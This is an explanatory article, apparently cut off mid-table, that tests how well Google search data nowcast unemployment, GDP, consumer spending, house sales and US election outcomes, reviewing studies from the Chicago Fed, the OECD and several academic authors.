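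The Chicago Fed now uses Google Trends in a regular publication. In June 2025, its *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025) described a trial model, and on 23 September the Chicago Fed (2025) launched its Labor Market Indicators, which include a twice-monthly estimate of the unemployment rate, ahead of the BLS report.

Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, explain how it works. The model has 13 inputs, one of which is the Google Trends topic for unemployment. The others include benefit claims, job advertisements, surveys and economists' own forecasts. From these it estimates how quickly people are leaving jobs for unemployment and how quickly the unemployed are leaving unemployment. If 1.5% of workers enter unemployment each month and 30% of the unemployed leave it, and both rates continue, unemployment settles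 at

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 30) = 4.8%

The model estimates the change in the official rate from the change in this number since the previous month. It shrinks that estimate towards zero because the rate barely moves in most months.

Google searches are among the four inputs with the strongest links to the model's underlying factors, along with two measures of benefit claims and a survey question about whether jobs are plentiful. That does not show how much they improve the estimate. Brave and colleagues tested the model on data from January 2018 to March 2026, with these mean absolute errors:

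| Forecast | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.14 |
| Full model without economists' forecasts | 0.18 |
| Also without benefit claims and official hiring and layoff rates | 0.27 |
| Economists' consensus | 0.23 |
| No change from last month | 0.30 |

The third version relies on searches, job advertisements and surveys. It is about 11% better than assuming no change, but worse than the economists' consensus. Brave and colleagues do not test a version that leaves out only the searches, so it is unknown how much the searches contribute. Most of the full model's advantage comes from the pandemic. In more normal times, the full model has been about as accurate as the two simpler forecasts.

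### The missing jobs figures of autumn 2025

The Chicago Fed's indicators were a week old when the US government shut down on 1 October 2025 and the BLS stopped publishing. Reuters reported the Chicago Fed's estimate of September unemployment, 4.3%, and noted that it drew on data from Indeed and Google. Search data was therefore one of many inputs that helped fill the gap.

The estimate for October was 4.36%, according to Axios' *The U.S. job market is slowing, not collapsing* (2025). Nobody can check it because the BLS never carried out its household survey for that month. Kitco's *US unemployment rate rounds up to 4.4% in October, Chicago Fed estimates* (2025) reports that the government had sent as many as 750,000 federal workers home without pay, which could have added up to 0.4 percentage points to the rate, and that the Chicago Fed expected its model to capture only part of this effect.

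November is the only month after the October gap that allows a real comparison. investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025) reports an estimate of 4.44%, slightly below the bank's revised figure for October. On 16 December, the Economic Policy Institute's *Federal layoffs trigger a sharp slowdown in job growth* (2025) reported an official rate of 4.6%. The estimate was about 0.16 points too low, which is close to the model's average error in the historical test. Brave and colleagues leave the last quarter of 2025 out of that test because the official data were incomplete, so their accuracy figures do not cover the months when people most needed the estimate.

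The shutdown also stopped the national release of weekly jobless claims, but most states kept publishing their own numbers. Goldman Sachs added these up to estimate 224,000 claims for one week in early autumn, Cheddar reported. Actual filings are better evidence than searches about filing, and the state numbers were available almost as quickly as Google's search data.

The newsletter Opening Bell Daily used searches in place of the missing September jobs report. Its co-founder, Phil Rosen, wrote that searches for "second job", "new job", "job security" and "part time" were at record highs, above their levels in the 2008 crash, and took this as proof of a labor market in trouble, according to Raw Story's *Economist 'unsettled' by lack of an official jobs report amid Trump's shutdown*. Yet unemployment was below 5%, compared with a peak of 10% after the crash. People who already have work make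 many of these searches, particularly those for a second job, and they may well have been short of money or worried without being unemployed.

### More worry and fewer claims in 2026

In autumn 2026, a similar gap opened between concern about jobs and unemployment claims. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a Pew survey from around the start of October in which 48% of American adults were very concerned that people who want to work can't find jobs, up from 27% in July 2022. Yet unemployment claims fell to 181,000 in the last full week of November, the lowest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving, but claims had already been near 200,000 since mid-September.

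Both can be true because companies were laying off few people and also hiring few. Brave and colleagues calculate that slower hiring accounts for almost 80% of the rise in their model's unemployment rate between early 2023 and March 2026. When unemployment rises this way, people already out of work stay out longer, and hardly anyone new needs to file for benefits. Searches about filing would then not reflect most of the increase, even if they tracked claims perfectly.

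If the difference between the two kinds of search holds, searches for benefits should have stayed low in autumn 2026, along with claims, while searches for jobs may have risen with the worry. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two for those months. Indeed's figures stop in the spring and cover its own site, not Google. The closest evidence is from *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which compared views of Wikipedia articles about layoffs with the official layoff rate, using data retrieved in August 2026, and found no clear predictive signal.

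## Do searches help to estimate GDP, consumer spending and house sales?

No specific search tracks gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, the way some searches track job losses. People don't change what they type into Google because the economy grew by 0.2% last quarter instead of 0.4%. A search-based estimate of GDP has to combine many weak signals, such as searches for cars, holidays, mortgages and bankruptcy. Some parts of GDP, such as factories' spending on machines and ministries' spending on staff, hardly show up in searches at all.

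GDP is a quarterly figure, so there are only about 90 values since Google's data begin in 2004, and Google offers more than a thousand search categories that could be used to explain them. Forecasters also know a good deal about the quarter before GDP is published, from monthly figures such as industrial production and from business surveys, which come out earlier still.

### Thirteen estimates in one quarter

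Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, estimated quarterly GDP growth in the euro area, Germany and the United States, with a new estimate in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. They used weekly search data from the European Central Bank instead of the Google Trends index. These data measure the change in searches in each category since January 2004. The euro area data had 1,776 series, 296 for each of six countries. To estimate growth in early 2014, they had about 35 quarters of past GDP data.

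They first discard most of the search series. For each one, they run a regression that explains GDP growth using a business survey, industrial production and that search series. They then divide the weight on the searches by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the weight is. A weight of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2 gives 3, so they keep the series. If the standard error were 0.5, the result would be 1.2, and they would usually discard it. Because the regression already includes the official data, they keep a series only if it explains some GDP growth that those data do not.

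Chance still lets many through. If the threshold admits 5% of useless series, about 89 of 1,776 will pass. Ferrara and Simoni therefore estimate the final equation by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimize

sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights

The second term penalizes large weights. If searches for car dealers and car loans almost always move together, an ordinary regression might give them weights of 10 and −9. These weights nearly cancel out in past data, but they make the estimate far too high or too low as soon as the two searches diverge. Ridge regression would give each a weight of about 0.5.

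The table shows root mean squared errors for the euro area, in percentage points of growth. This measure gives more weight to large misses than the mean absolute error does. If two estimates miss by 1 and 7 points, the mean absolute error is 4 and the root mean squared error is √((1 + 49) ÷ 2) = 5.

| Week | New official data | Searches, 2014–16 | Official, 2014–16 | Both, 2014–16 | Searches, 2017–18 | Official, 2017–18 | Both, 2017–18 |
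|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.30 | – | – | 0.38 | – | – |
| 5 | survey, month 1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 9 | survey, month 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 11 | industrial production, month 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 13 | survey, month 3 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

In the calm years from 2014 to early 2016, official data became more accurate than searches in week 5, as soon as the first survey arrived. Adding searches to the official data still cut the error by 14% in week 9, but increased the error once industrial production figures were available. In 2017 and 2018, when growth first picked up and then slowed sharply, official data alone never did better than searches alone. Using both cut the error by 44% to 59% compared with official data alone.

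Those are large gains, but they come from only eight quarters, so one or two good estimates could account for much of them. The baseline is also weak. In Germany, the error from official data alone in 2014–16 rose from 0.29 in week 11 to 0.43 in week 13, after another survey had become available. A good baseline should not get so much worse with more information, and a weak one makes searches look more useful. For weeks 1 to 4, the main results include no estimate made without searches, although a forecaster could at least have assumed average growth. Ferrara and Simoni still reached the same conclusions when they repeated the 2014–16 test with the figures available at the time, adding the previous quarter's growth once it was out.

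They also tested the recession of 2008–2009 and concluded that searches were more accurate than official data during that period. This was true in the euro area, where the error in week 5 was 0.77 with searches alone and 1.53 with official data alone. The results for the United States are mixed. Official data did better in week 5 and in week 13, when the error was 0.78 with official data and 1.22 with searches. In the recession, the search models did best when they used all the series, perhaps because series chosen for tracking a few years of steady growth track a collapse poorly. The first of these estimates was based on only 11 earlier quarters of data.

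### The OECD Weekly Tracker

A single country's GDP record is too short for most machine-learning methods. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, warn that complex models tend to fit the noise in such a record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, dealt with this by pooling data from 46 countries in its Weekly Tracker, which Woloszko (2020) describes in *Tracking Activity in Real Time with Google Trends*. With 61 quarters from each country, the tracker had 2,806 observations.

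Pooling works only if the searches mean the same thing everywhere, so Woloszko used categories and topics, which Google defines across languages. He chose 215 categories and 33 topics by judgement. The method then has three steps:

1. For each country, calculate how far searches in each category have changed from a year earlier, and remove the long decline that most categories share. Their shares of all searches have shrunk since 2004 as more people began using Google for more things.
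2. Train a neural network to estimate a quarter's GDP growth, also measured from a year earlier, from the quarter's search changes and the name of the country.
3. Feed a single week's search changes into the same network, and read the output as the growth of "weekly GDP".

A neural network consists of many small calculations called neurons. Each neuron in the Tracker adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total on only if it is above zero. The network has a layer of 100 neurons followed by a layer of 20, and Woloszko averages five such networks. The network can represent thresholds, which an ordinary regression cannot. For example, a neuron could output zero until searches for unemployment benefits are 20% above last year's, and then lower the estimate a little for every further rise. Woloszko found that these searches mattered more when they were already high.

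The third step assumes that a relationship between quarterly figures also holds for weekly ones. Nobody can check this directly because no statistical office publishes weekly GDP. Woloszko instead compared the Tracker with Google's data on visits to workplaces and leisure sites. In the five countries shown, both fell at about the same time in March 2020, though the Tracker fell slightly earlier in Japan.

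He could test the quarterly version against real GDP, training the network for each quarter only on earlier quarters. The baseline model used only past GDP growth. The table shows how much larger or smaller the Tracker's root mean squared error was than the baseline's.

| Period | Median country | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2020 | 17% smaller | 51% smaller | 18% smaller |
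| 2008–2010 | 8% smaller | 13% smaller | 54% larger |
| First half of 2020 | 41% smaller | 56% smaller | 26% smaller |

Over the whole period, the Tracker did worse than the baseline in 11 of the 43 countries listed, including Australia, South Korea and Russia. Its best results came in 2020, when the baseline did very badly because past GDP contains no information about a lockdown. Even then, the Tracker captured on average only 60% of the fall in GDP in the second quarter. In the third quarter, its average error was about 1 percentage point in the 22 countries that had reported, where GDP was typically almost 5% lower than a year earlier.

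The Tracker is useful because search data are ready after five days, while standard data come out later. France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020. Ten days later, the official consumer confidence index showed a drop from 104 to 103. The first hard figures for March, which showed a 17.9% fall in household consumption, appeared on 30 April. Woloszko writes that once standard data are out, the Tracker is not, on average, more accurate than models that use them.

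The Tracker's weekly estimates for that spring are weaker evidence. They show American growth falling from 2.4% in the first week of March to −10.2% in the last, but Woloszko calculated them later, with a network trained on GDP figures that already included the collapse. The 60% figure is a fairer measure of what a forecaster would have seen at the time.

Woloszko thinks a weekly measure would have added little in the ordinary years of 2017–2019, and the Tracker did not last long after the pandemic. Alphacast's copy of the series, the *Activity* dataset, ends on 23 April 2023 and is labelled "discontinued". The OECD explained on its *Weekly Tracker of GDP growth* site that it was revising the Tracker for the post-COVID world and would publish no new data in the meantime. It does not appear to have resumed publication. *Nowcasting with panels and alternative data* (Woloszko, 2024), the academic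 version, appeared in a forecasting journal after the series had stopped.

The OECD has continued to use searches. *Nowcasting the growth rate of the ICT sector* describes how it used them to estimate the growth of the information technology sector for a 2024 report. But the weekly GDP series ended in 2023, so it cannot show whether the method works in today's economy.

### Consumer spending

Search data should be more useful for estimating consumer spending than for GDP as a whole, because so many searches are about things people might buy. The usual alternative is a survey of consumer confidence.

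In 2011, Vosen and Schmidt compared searches with confidence surveys as predictors of consumer spending in the United States. *An Artificial Trend Index for Private Consumption Using Google Trends* (Tenorio, Alpiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that their search indicator predicted consumption better than the country's two main confidence surveys, especially out of sample. This need not conflict with the finding by Niesert and colleagues that searches barely help to estimate confidence itself, since people can look for a new washing machine without being cheerful about the economy. The surveys are also fairly easy to improve on. Other studies that Tenorio and colleagues review find that confidence indexes do little for out-of-sample forecasts and matter mainly in crises and other unsettled periods.

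Tenorio and colleagues built their own search index for Peru, where private consumption is about 64% of GDP and the figures arrive on average 45 days after the quarter ends. They began with about 130 search terms, kept 26 for the consumption index, and combined them using neural networks. They then tested whether a model based on employment, consumer credit, mortgages and prices became more accurate when they added searches from one category at a time.

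The food and tourism categories helped most, with mean squared errors of 2.35 and 2.02, compared with 3.56 to 4.51 for personal care, transport and recreation. Using all the categories together lowered the error further, to 1.69. Tourism includes searches for hotels, airlines and tour packages. The final list for food contains only "restaurants" and "Pizza Hut", and only "restaurants" for the consumption index.

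It is hard to tell how much the searches improved the forecasts. Tenorio and colleagues report statistical tests that favor the models with searches, but they don't give the error of the model without them. Their root mean squared errors also don't equal the square roots of their mean squared errors, as they should. The test data begin in June 2022, when Peruvians were still returning to travel and restaurants after the pandemic. Searches for hotels may be less informative in a year when travel is stable.

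### House sales and prices

People usually search for months before they buy a home, so searches could help to forecast sales as well as to nowcast them. Wu and Brynjolfsson (2015) tested both for each American state. Their baseline model used past sales, past prices and population. They then added searches in Google's "real estate agencies" category and, for some estimates, its "real estate listings" category. They picked the categories using data up to 2008 and tested the model on the period from 2009 to the third quarter of 2011, so the test data did not influence the choice of categories.

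| Estimate | Mean absolute error without searches | With searches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, this quarter | 17.4% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| Sales, next quarter | 18.5% | 17.2% | 7.1% |
| Prices, this quarter | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Prices, next quarter | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

Searches improved predictions of next quarter's home sales more than predictions of this quarter's. Wu and Brynjolfsson point out that selling a home took an average of ten months in 2011, so some of today's searches relate to sales that will happen much later. Next quarter's sales are also harder to predict with the baseline, because they are two quarters beyond the latest sales figures instead of one.

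Another reason prices are harder to predict from these searches is that buyers and sellers both look for agents. More buyers push prices up and more sellers push them down, while either can lead to more sales. Wu and Brynjolfsson tried to separate the two groups. They found that searches about home loans, which come mostly from buyers, seemed to go with higher prices, but they found no set of searches that reliably identified sellers.

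For the country as a whole, they also compared their forecasts with those of the National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade group. Over ten quarters, their average error for next quarter's sales was 8.4%, against 11.0% for the association, an improvement of almost 24%. For the current quarter there was no significant difference. But the association's forecasts were too high in 20 of the 22 quarters from 2006 to 2011, so simply lowering them might have closed much of the gap. The period also covered a housing bust and its aftermath. The 7% gain over the baseline is a better guide to what searches contributed.

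Wu and Brynjolfsson found that searches for home appliances rose about six months after house sales did, presumably because people move in before they replace appliances. Those searches might help a shop forecast its orders, but they come too late to predict house sales.

### Where searches add the most

Search data help most clearly when no other data are available, as in the first four weeks of a quarter in the euro area, or the six weeks between the French lockdown in March 2020 and the first hard figures. They also help when the economy suddenly changes direction. The euro-area results for 2008–2009 and 2017–2018 fit this pattern, as do the Tracker's results for 2020, but the American results for 2008–2009 fit it only in part.

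There is less evidence that searches help more in countries where official statistics are few or late, although one would also expect them to. *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* uses more than 300 variables, including searches and satellite images of lights at night. Its estimates are more accurate than a benchmark designed by people, but the result does not separate what the searches added from what the lights added. The Tracker's gains over its baseline were not generally larger in poorer countries either. They were larger in the United States than in India or Brazil, and in Argentina the Tracker did worse than the baseline.

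This may be partly because places with little official data often have little search data too. Wu and Brynjolfsson's model helped most in states with many house sales, and its price estimates were particularly bad in Montana and South Dakota.

### Card payments, payrolls and language models

When Choi and Varian began studying search data, these were among the few fast, free measures of the economy. Central banks and statistical offices can now also use card payments, restaurant bookings, flight departures and electricity consumption. Card payments measure consumption more directly than searches do, because the money has been spent. Payroll companies such as ADP in the United States can count the people they pay, which measures employment more directly than job searches do.

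Searches still have two advantages over these sources. People may search before they buy, and search data go back to 2004 in dozens of countries, while Google's mobility data start in February 2020. Woloszko notes that the short history of card and traffic data makes it hard to work out how they relate to GDP. Tenorio and colleagues review a Spanish study that included card data among its indicators. In that study, searches added considerable value when combined with traditional statistics and measures of uncertainty.

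Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a newer alternative. They can search the web for news, company reports and official releases, and turn what they find into an estimate. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (August 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had four models estimate 16 American indicators every hour until each official release, for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The models could not have memorized the official numbers, because those did not exist yet. Memorization is a problem in most tests of language models on past data.

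The main score compares a model's estimates with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. It measures how well the differences would have predicted the stock market's reaction to the release, rather than the error directly. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 0.004, which is effectively a tie. Most of the others scored somewhat below the consensus but above a simple model based on past values.

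The better models did well on output and housing and came out about even on the labor market. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. In simulated bets on GDP, three of the four models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's estimate would have, and only the New York Fed's estimate earned more than all four. On inflation, the Cleveland Fed and the economists' consensus did better than every model. Niesert and colleagues found that inflation is hard to predict from search data too. In a later test in July and August 2026, a team of agents using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080.

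Zhao and colleagues did not test a model based on search volume, so their results do not show whether language models or searches give better estimates. Their baseline, the economists' consensus, is much harder to beat than those in most search studies, and a search model that beats a forecast based on past GDP growth may still be much less accurate than the consensus. Housing would suit a direct comparison because Wu and Brynjolfsson's search model and some of the language models have both outperformed professional forecasters there.

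## Does the candidate who is searched for more win US elections?

Economists mostly use searches to correct an estimate they already have. People who predict elections from searches usually use a cruder rule, that the candidate with more searches before the vote will win. They assume that people look up candidates they are thinking of voting for. Anyone who tests this rule must choose the search terms, the period and what counts as winning, and in each of the last three presidential elections, whether the rule was right depends on one of those choices.

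### Six presidential elections

| Election | More searches | Popular vote | Electoral College |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bush | Bush | Bush |
| 2008 | Obama | Obama | Obama |
| 2012 | Obama | Obama | Obama |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | Trump |
| 2020 | Biden in the last days, Trump over a longer period | Biden | Biden |
| 2024 | Unclear, probably Trump | Trump | Trump |

The first three rows come from Gabriel, a finance professor, and Stephens-Davidowitz, an economist, who wrote about searches and voting in the *New York Times* shortly before the 2016 election. George W. Bush and Barack Obama won as incumbents in 2004 and 2012, so predicting that the incumbent would win would have been just as accurate in those years.

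Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz add that a candidate's search volume in a state has predicted primary results. That is plausible because few people vote for someone they have never heard of, and many primary candidates start out almost unknown, whereas nearly everyone knows both names by the general election.

In 2016, Americans searched for Donald Trump about twice as often as they searched for Hillary Clinton. Trump became president, as the rule predicted, but Clinton won the popular vote by almost 3 million votes. The popular vote is the more natural test for a national count of searches, because the Electoral College result depends on which states a candidate wins, and nearly every state gives all its electors to one candidate.

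Predicting that the more-searched candidate would win did poorly state by state in 2016. BOL News' *Searches for Joe Biden surpass Donald Trump, Google Trends* (2020) reports that Trump led searches in 38 states on the eve of that election. He won 30, so picking the search leader in each state gets at least eight wrong. Assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2012 gets only six wrong. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz found Trump's biggest search leads in Vermont and California, two of the states where he went on to do worst. They thought his searches were more likely a sign of strong reactions to him than of hidden support.

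The Canadian magazine Maclean's nevertheless came close to the Electoral College result. It calculated 309 electoral votes for Trump and 229 for Clinton from 90 days of American searches for their full names. The states they won had 306 and 232 electoral votes. Maclean's downloaded the data before the polls closed but published the calculation afterwards.

The match looks like luck. Maclean's seems to have divided the 538 electoral votes in proportion to national searches, since 309 is 57% of 538, but a candidate with 57% of the national vote would normally win far more than 57% of the electors. Other search counts would have given different results. Fox News reported that Trump had 55% of searches in the last days of the campaign, which would give him 296 electors, and the two-to-one ratio would give him 359.

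In 2020, whether the more-searched candidate won depends on the period measured. On Election Day, Joe Biden had 49% of candidate searches over the past day and Trump had 45%, according to Google figures reported in Fox News' *Google's top election searches show the issues Americans are concerned about*. The day before, the split was 50% to 47%. Google warned that the figures "should not be considered an indication of voter intent." Biden won, so the rule held for searches in the last days of the campaign.

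Over a longer period, search volume seems to have failed to predict the winner in 2020. Glauser, Savoy and Schmid, in *Monitoring of the Last US Presidential Elections*, tracked queries on many search engines and found that Americans searched for Trump more often than for Biden. Stunson (2020) reported that Trump also led Google searches in Texas over the 30 days before the election, and he won that state. In April 2020, Modern Diplomacy's *Can these 6 worldwide Google search trends predict the 2020 US presidential election?* (2020) interpreted worldwide searches as a sign that Trump would be re-elected, although most of the people searching could not vote in the United States.

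The entry for 2024 is the least certain, because nobody seems to have published a clean count of American searches in the weeks before the vote. Google's year-end lists rank people by how much their searches rose over the previous year. Fortune (2024) reports that Trump came first and Kamala Harris third among people worldwide, and Tech.co's *Donald Trump, Diddy and Demure Among Most Googled Terms of 2024* puts them second and fifth on the American list. Trump probably had more searches than Harris in 2023 too, so his larger rise suggests that he led over the whole of 2024. But the *US Presidential Election Dashboard* from Pi Datametrics, a company that sells search data, had Harris, who only became a candidate in July, ahead over three months of the campaign.

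A list for the whole year also includes the weeks after the vote, when people look up the winner. Deccan Herald noted that searches for the candidates were even higher the day after the election than on the day itself. *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2011) shows how much this can matter, using tweets about a special Senate election in Massachusetts. In the six days before the vote, 54% of the tweets were about Martha Coakley, who lost. Adding tweets from Election Day and the ten hours after it gave the winner, Scott Brown, 53%, almost exactly his share of the vote.

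### How often a coin would do as well

If the rule gets five of six elections right, that may not mean much, because coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. One of them gets every election right and six get exactly one wrong, so the chance of getting at least five right is (6 + 1) ÷ 64 = 7/64.

The score of five also depends on which search periods are used. In the table below, the favorable periods are the last days of 2020 and the whole of 2024, and the unfavorable ones are the longer period in 2020 and Pi Datametrics' three months in 2024.

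| What counts as winning | Periods for 2020 and 2024 | Right | Chance that a coin does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral College | favorable | 6 of 6 | 2% |
| Popular vote | favorable | 5 of 6 | 11% |
| Electoral College | unfavorable | 4 of 6 | 34% |
| Popular vote | unfavorable | 3 of 6 | 66% |

An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the results can count 2016, 2020 and 2024 as successes. Only 2004, 2008 and 2012 therefore test the rule, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

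Beating a coin flip is a low standard, since anyone predicting an election can also look at the polls. GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* reports that Clinton led the polls for almost all of the 2016 campaign and that Biden led them for months in 2020. Both won the popular vote. The strongest argument for the search rule is that the more-searched candidate, Trump, became president in 2016 although the polls favored Clinton.

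### A perfect record up to 2016

*Google Trends as a Predictor of Presidential Elections* (Prado-Román, Gómez-Martínez and Orden-Cruz, 2021) reports that the candidate with the most searches won all nine elections it examined, four American and five Canadian. It measured searches over the last one, two and three months before each election. The probability of picking all nine winners by coin flip is 1 in 512.

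They count 2016 as a success, so for them winning means taking office. Canada's 2019 election raises the same issue, because the Conservatives received more votes while Justin Trudeau's Liberals won more seats and stayed in power. Their definition is reasonable because most people want to know who will govern, but it favors the method in both elections where it matters.

The figure of one in 512 also holds only if Prado-Román and colleagues settled on the rule before they saw any results. They chose the countries, periods and search terms after all nine elections were over, and they do not explain how they chose the terms.

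The 2020 election was a chance to test the method properly. They wrote that it would be necessary to monitor that election, but they don't seem to have named a winner beforehand. Their method uses months of searches instead of days, so it would probably have predicted a win for Trump, who lost. This is uncertain because Glauser and colleagues' count covers several search engines and may not cover exactly the months the method uses.

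People still cited the perfect record after 2020. In 2023, Cultural Currents Institute's *Which Presidential Candidate is in the Lead (According to Google)?* quoted it in support of a ranking of presidential candidates based on searches from that May, almost a year and a half before the election.

### Races for Congress

Congressional elections allow a much larger test. Every two years, voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 seats in the Senate. In 2011, Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj of Wellesley College tested the search rule on the races of 2008 and 2010. The Journalist's Resource's *Predicting U.S. elections through search volume in Google Trends* gives the share of races in which it picked the winner:

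| Races | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Search data for both candidates | 43% | 40% |
| The highly contested ones among them | 33% | 39% |
| Search data for only one candidate | 70% | 52% |
| The highly contested ones among them | 81% | 39% |

If Google had data for only one candidate, the other had too few searches to register, and the rule picks the one with data.

In races where both candidates had search data, the candidate with fewer searches won 57% of the time in one year and 60% in the other, so picking the more-searched candidate did worse than flipping a coin. That could still be chance if there were few such races. In 100 races, coin flips would pick between 40 and 60 winners about 95% of the time.

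The drop from 81% in 2008 to 39% in 2010 shows the risk of testing a rule on a single election. Someone who had studied only 2008 would have found that the rule worked well in close races, where a forecast is most useful.

Incumbents win about 85% of the time, so picking the incumbent is a far better method than picking the candidate who is searched for more. The comparison slightly favors incumbency, because the 85% includes many safe seats where a challenger may have had too few searches to appear in Google Trends. But incumbents can do well in close races too. Gayo-Avello and colleagues studied six highly contested Senate races from 2010, and incumbents won all three in which they ran. Counting tweets picked the winner in three of the six races, and its estimates of vote share were off by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 2 or 3 points for professional polls.

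The rule may do worse than chance because voters already know their incumbent. *Can electoral popularity be predicted using socially generated big data?* (2013) suggests that new candidates generate more searches than familiar ones. If people look up the challenger and then vote for the incumbent, the candidate with more searches will usually lose. That would explain the results from 2008 and 2010, but it is a guess without a breakdown of the races by incumbency.

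The 2022 Senate race in Georgia fits this explanation. Herschel Walker, a former football star, challenged Senator Raphael Warnock. Lundrigan compared searches for the two names in Georgia from 8 September to 8 November and found almost three times as many for Walker. Warnock finished narrowly ahead in November and won the runoff in December. The race shows that a candidate can have a huge lead in searches and still lose, but a single race proves little more than that, especially since Lundrigan picked it to show that comparing names doesn't work.

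Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the midterms were among the top searches on Google, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Elections Dominate Google Searches, 'Habibi Meaning' Makes Top 10* (2026). Two weeks before the vote, *Crime, healthcare, and immigration top Google's 2026 midterm election searches* (Parks, 2026) reported that Google ranked the 2026 midterms third in history by search interest, though Google's data begin in 2004 and cover only six midterms. These figures measure searches for the election and its issues, not for individual candidates, and nobody seems to have published a test of candidate searches for those races yet.

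A useful test using the 2026 elections would include every race in which both candidates have search data, measure searches over the same period in each race, and compare how often the candidate who is searched for more wins with how often the incumbent wins.

### Adding searches to the previous vote

Election researchers can also add search data to a good baseline, as economists do. Granka, who worked at Google at the time, tried this in *Using Online Search Traffic to Predict US Presidential Elections* (2013), predicting each state's vote in the 2012 election.

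The baseline is the state's previous vote:

Republican share = 1.75 + 0.94 × Republican share four years earlier

Granka fitted these numbers to the 102 results from the 50 states and Washington, DC, in 2004 and 2008. Granka writes that the previous vote explains about 85% of the variance, but the article's results table shows 80% to 81%. When applied to 2012, the baseline predicted the wrong winner in Indiana, Missouri, Montana and North Carolina.

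Granka then added searches from July of each election year, more than three months before the vote. For each candidate, Granka divided the state's search index by the national average. A value of 1.1 means that people in that state searched for the candidate 10% more than the national average. The simple rule could give every state to a candidate who fascinated the whole country. Dividing by the national average avoids this, because the average rises too.

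The final model also includes searches for "taxes," the share of residents with a college degree and the share of homes with a computer. The effect of candidate searches varies with computer ownership. In a state where 75% of homes have a computer, 10% more searches than average for the Republican change the predicted Republican share by

0.1 × (97.6 − 1.141 × 75) = 1.2 percentage points

and 10% more searches for the Democrat lower it by 1.8 points. If more than 86% of homes have a computer, extra searches for the Republican lower the predicted Republican vote, and it is hard to see why they should.

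Granka also tried the ratio of Republican to Democratic searches within each state, the study's closest measure of who was searched for more. The ratio was not statistically significant alongside the other variables, and Granka dropped it.

| | Previous vote only | With searches |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, 2004 and 2008 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average error in 2012, percentage points | 3.41 | 2.90 |
| Average prediction interval, percentage points | ±9.9 | ±6.2 |
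| States wrong in 2012 | 4 | 2 |

The model with searches got two states wrong, Indiana and Florida. A second version, which predicts the ratio of Republican to Democratic votes, got only Indiana wrong. The state predictions from Granka's model add up to 48.1% of the national vote for Mitt Romney, who received 47.4%.

Searches may not account for all of the improvement, because Granka added education and computer ownership at the same time and does not report a model with those two variables but without searches.

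The test is only partly out of sample. The weights come from 2004 and 2008, so the errors for 2012 test them, but the increase in R-squared does not. Granka also published the article in April 2013, when the result was known and could have influenced which variables stayed in the model. Granka calls the next presidential election the true test, but no one appears to have published that test.

The baseline is also easy to beat. In Missouri, the Republican share was 49.4% in 2008, so the equation predicts 1.75 + 0.94 × 49.4 = 48.2% for 2012. Romney received 53.9%. The equation lowers the Republican share in almost every state because Granka fitted it partly to 2008, when Republicans lost vote share nearly everywhere. They regained some of it in 2012.

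A forecaster who assumed that every state would repeat its 2008 vote would have got only Indiana and North Carolina wrong. The model with searches also got two states wrong. Granka's state-by-state figures imply that the forecaster's average error would have been about 2.5 percentage points. Adding searches improved a weak baseline model, but its average error was still higher, at 2.9 points.

States also may not search more for the candidate they prefer. In 2016, Trump's biggest search leads over Clinton were in two heavily Democratic states. The marketing agency thundertech noticed that states that voted Democratic in 2004 had searched more for Bush.

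### Forty-two elections at once

*Applying Google trends to analyze electoral Outcomes* (Erokhin, 2025) addresses the shortage of American elections by covering 42 national elections held in 2024, including the American presidential election, with 158 candidates and parties in total. For each election, Erokhin collected daily searches for up to five contenders in the week before the vote.

He then turned the index into shares. If two parties score 60 and 80 on one day, they get 43% and 57% of that day's searches. A party's score is the average of its seven daily shares. The regression across all 158 contenders is

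share of votes = 3.3 + 0.767 × share of searches

so a party with 40% of the searches would get about 34% of the votes. The R-squared is 0.515.

That looks like strong support for the rule, but part of the correlation comes from combining races of different sizes. In a two-way race, the contenders average 50% of the searches and 50% of the votes. In a five-way race, they average 20% of each. Both numbers are higher in small races, whether or not searches have anything to do with who wins. Four invented races show the effect:

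| Race | Shares of searches (%) | Shares of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| Two-way | 60, 40 | 45, 55 |
| Five-way | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 |
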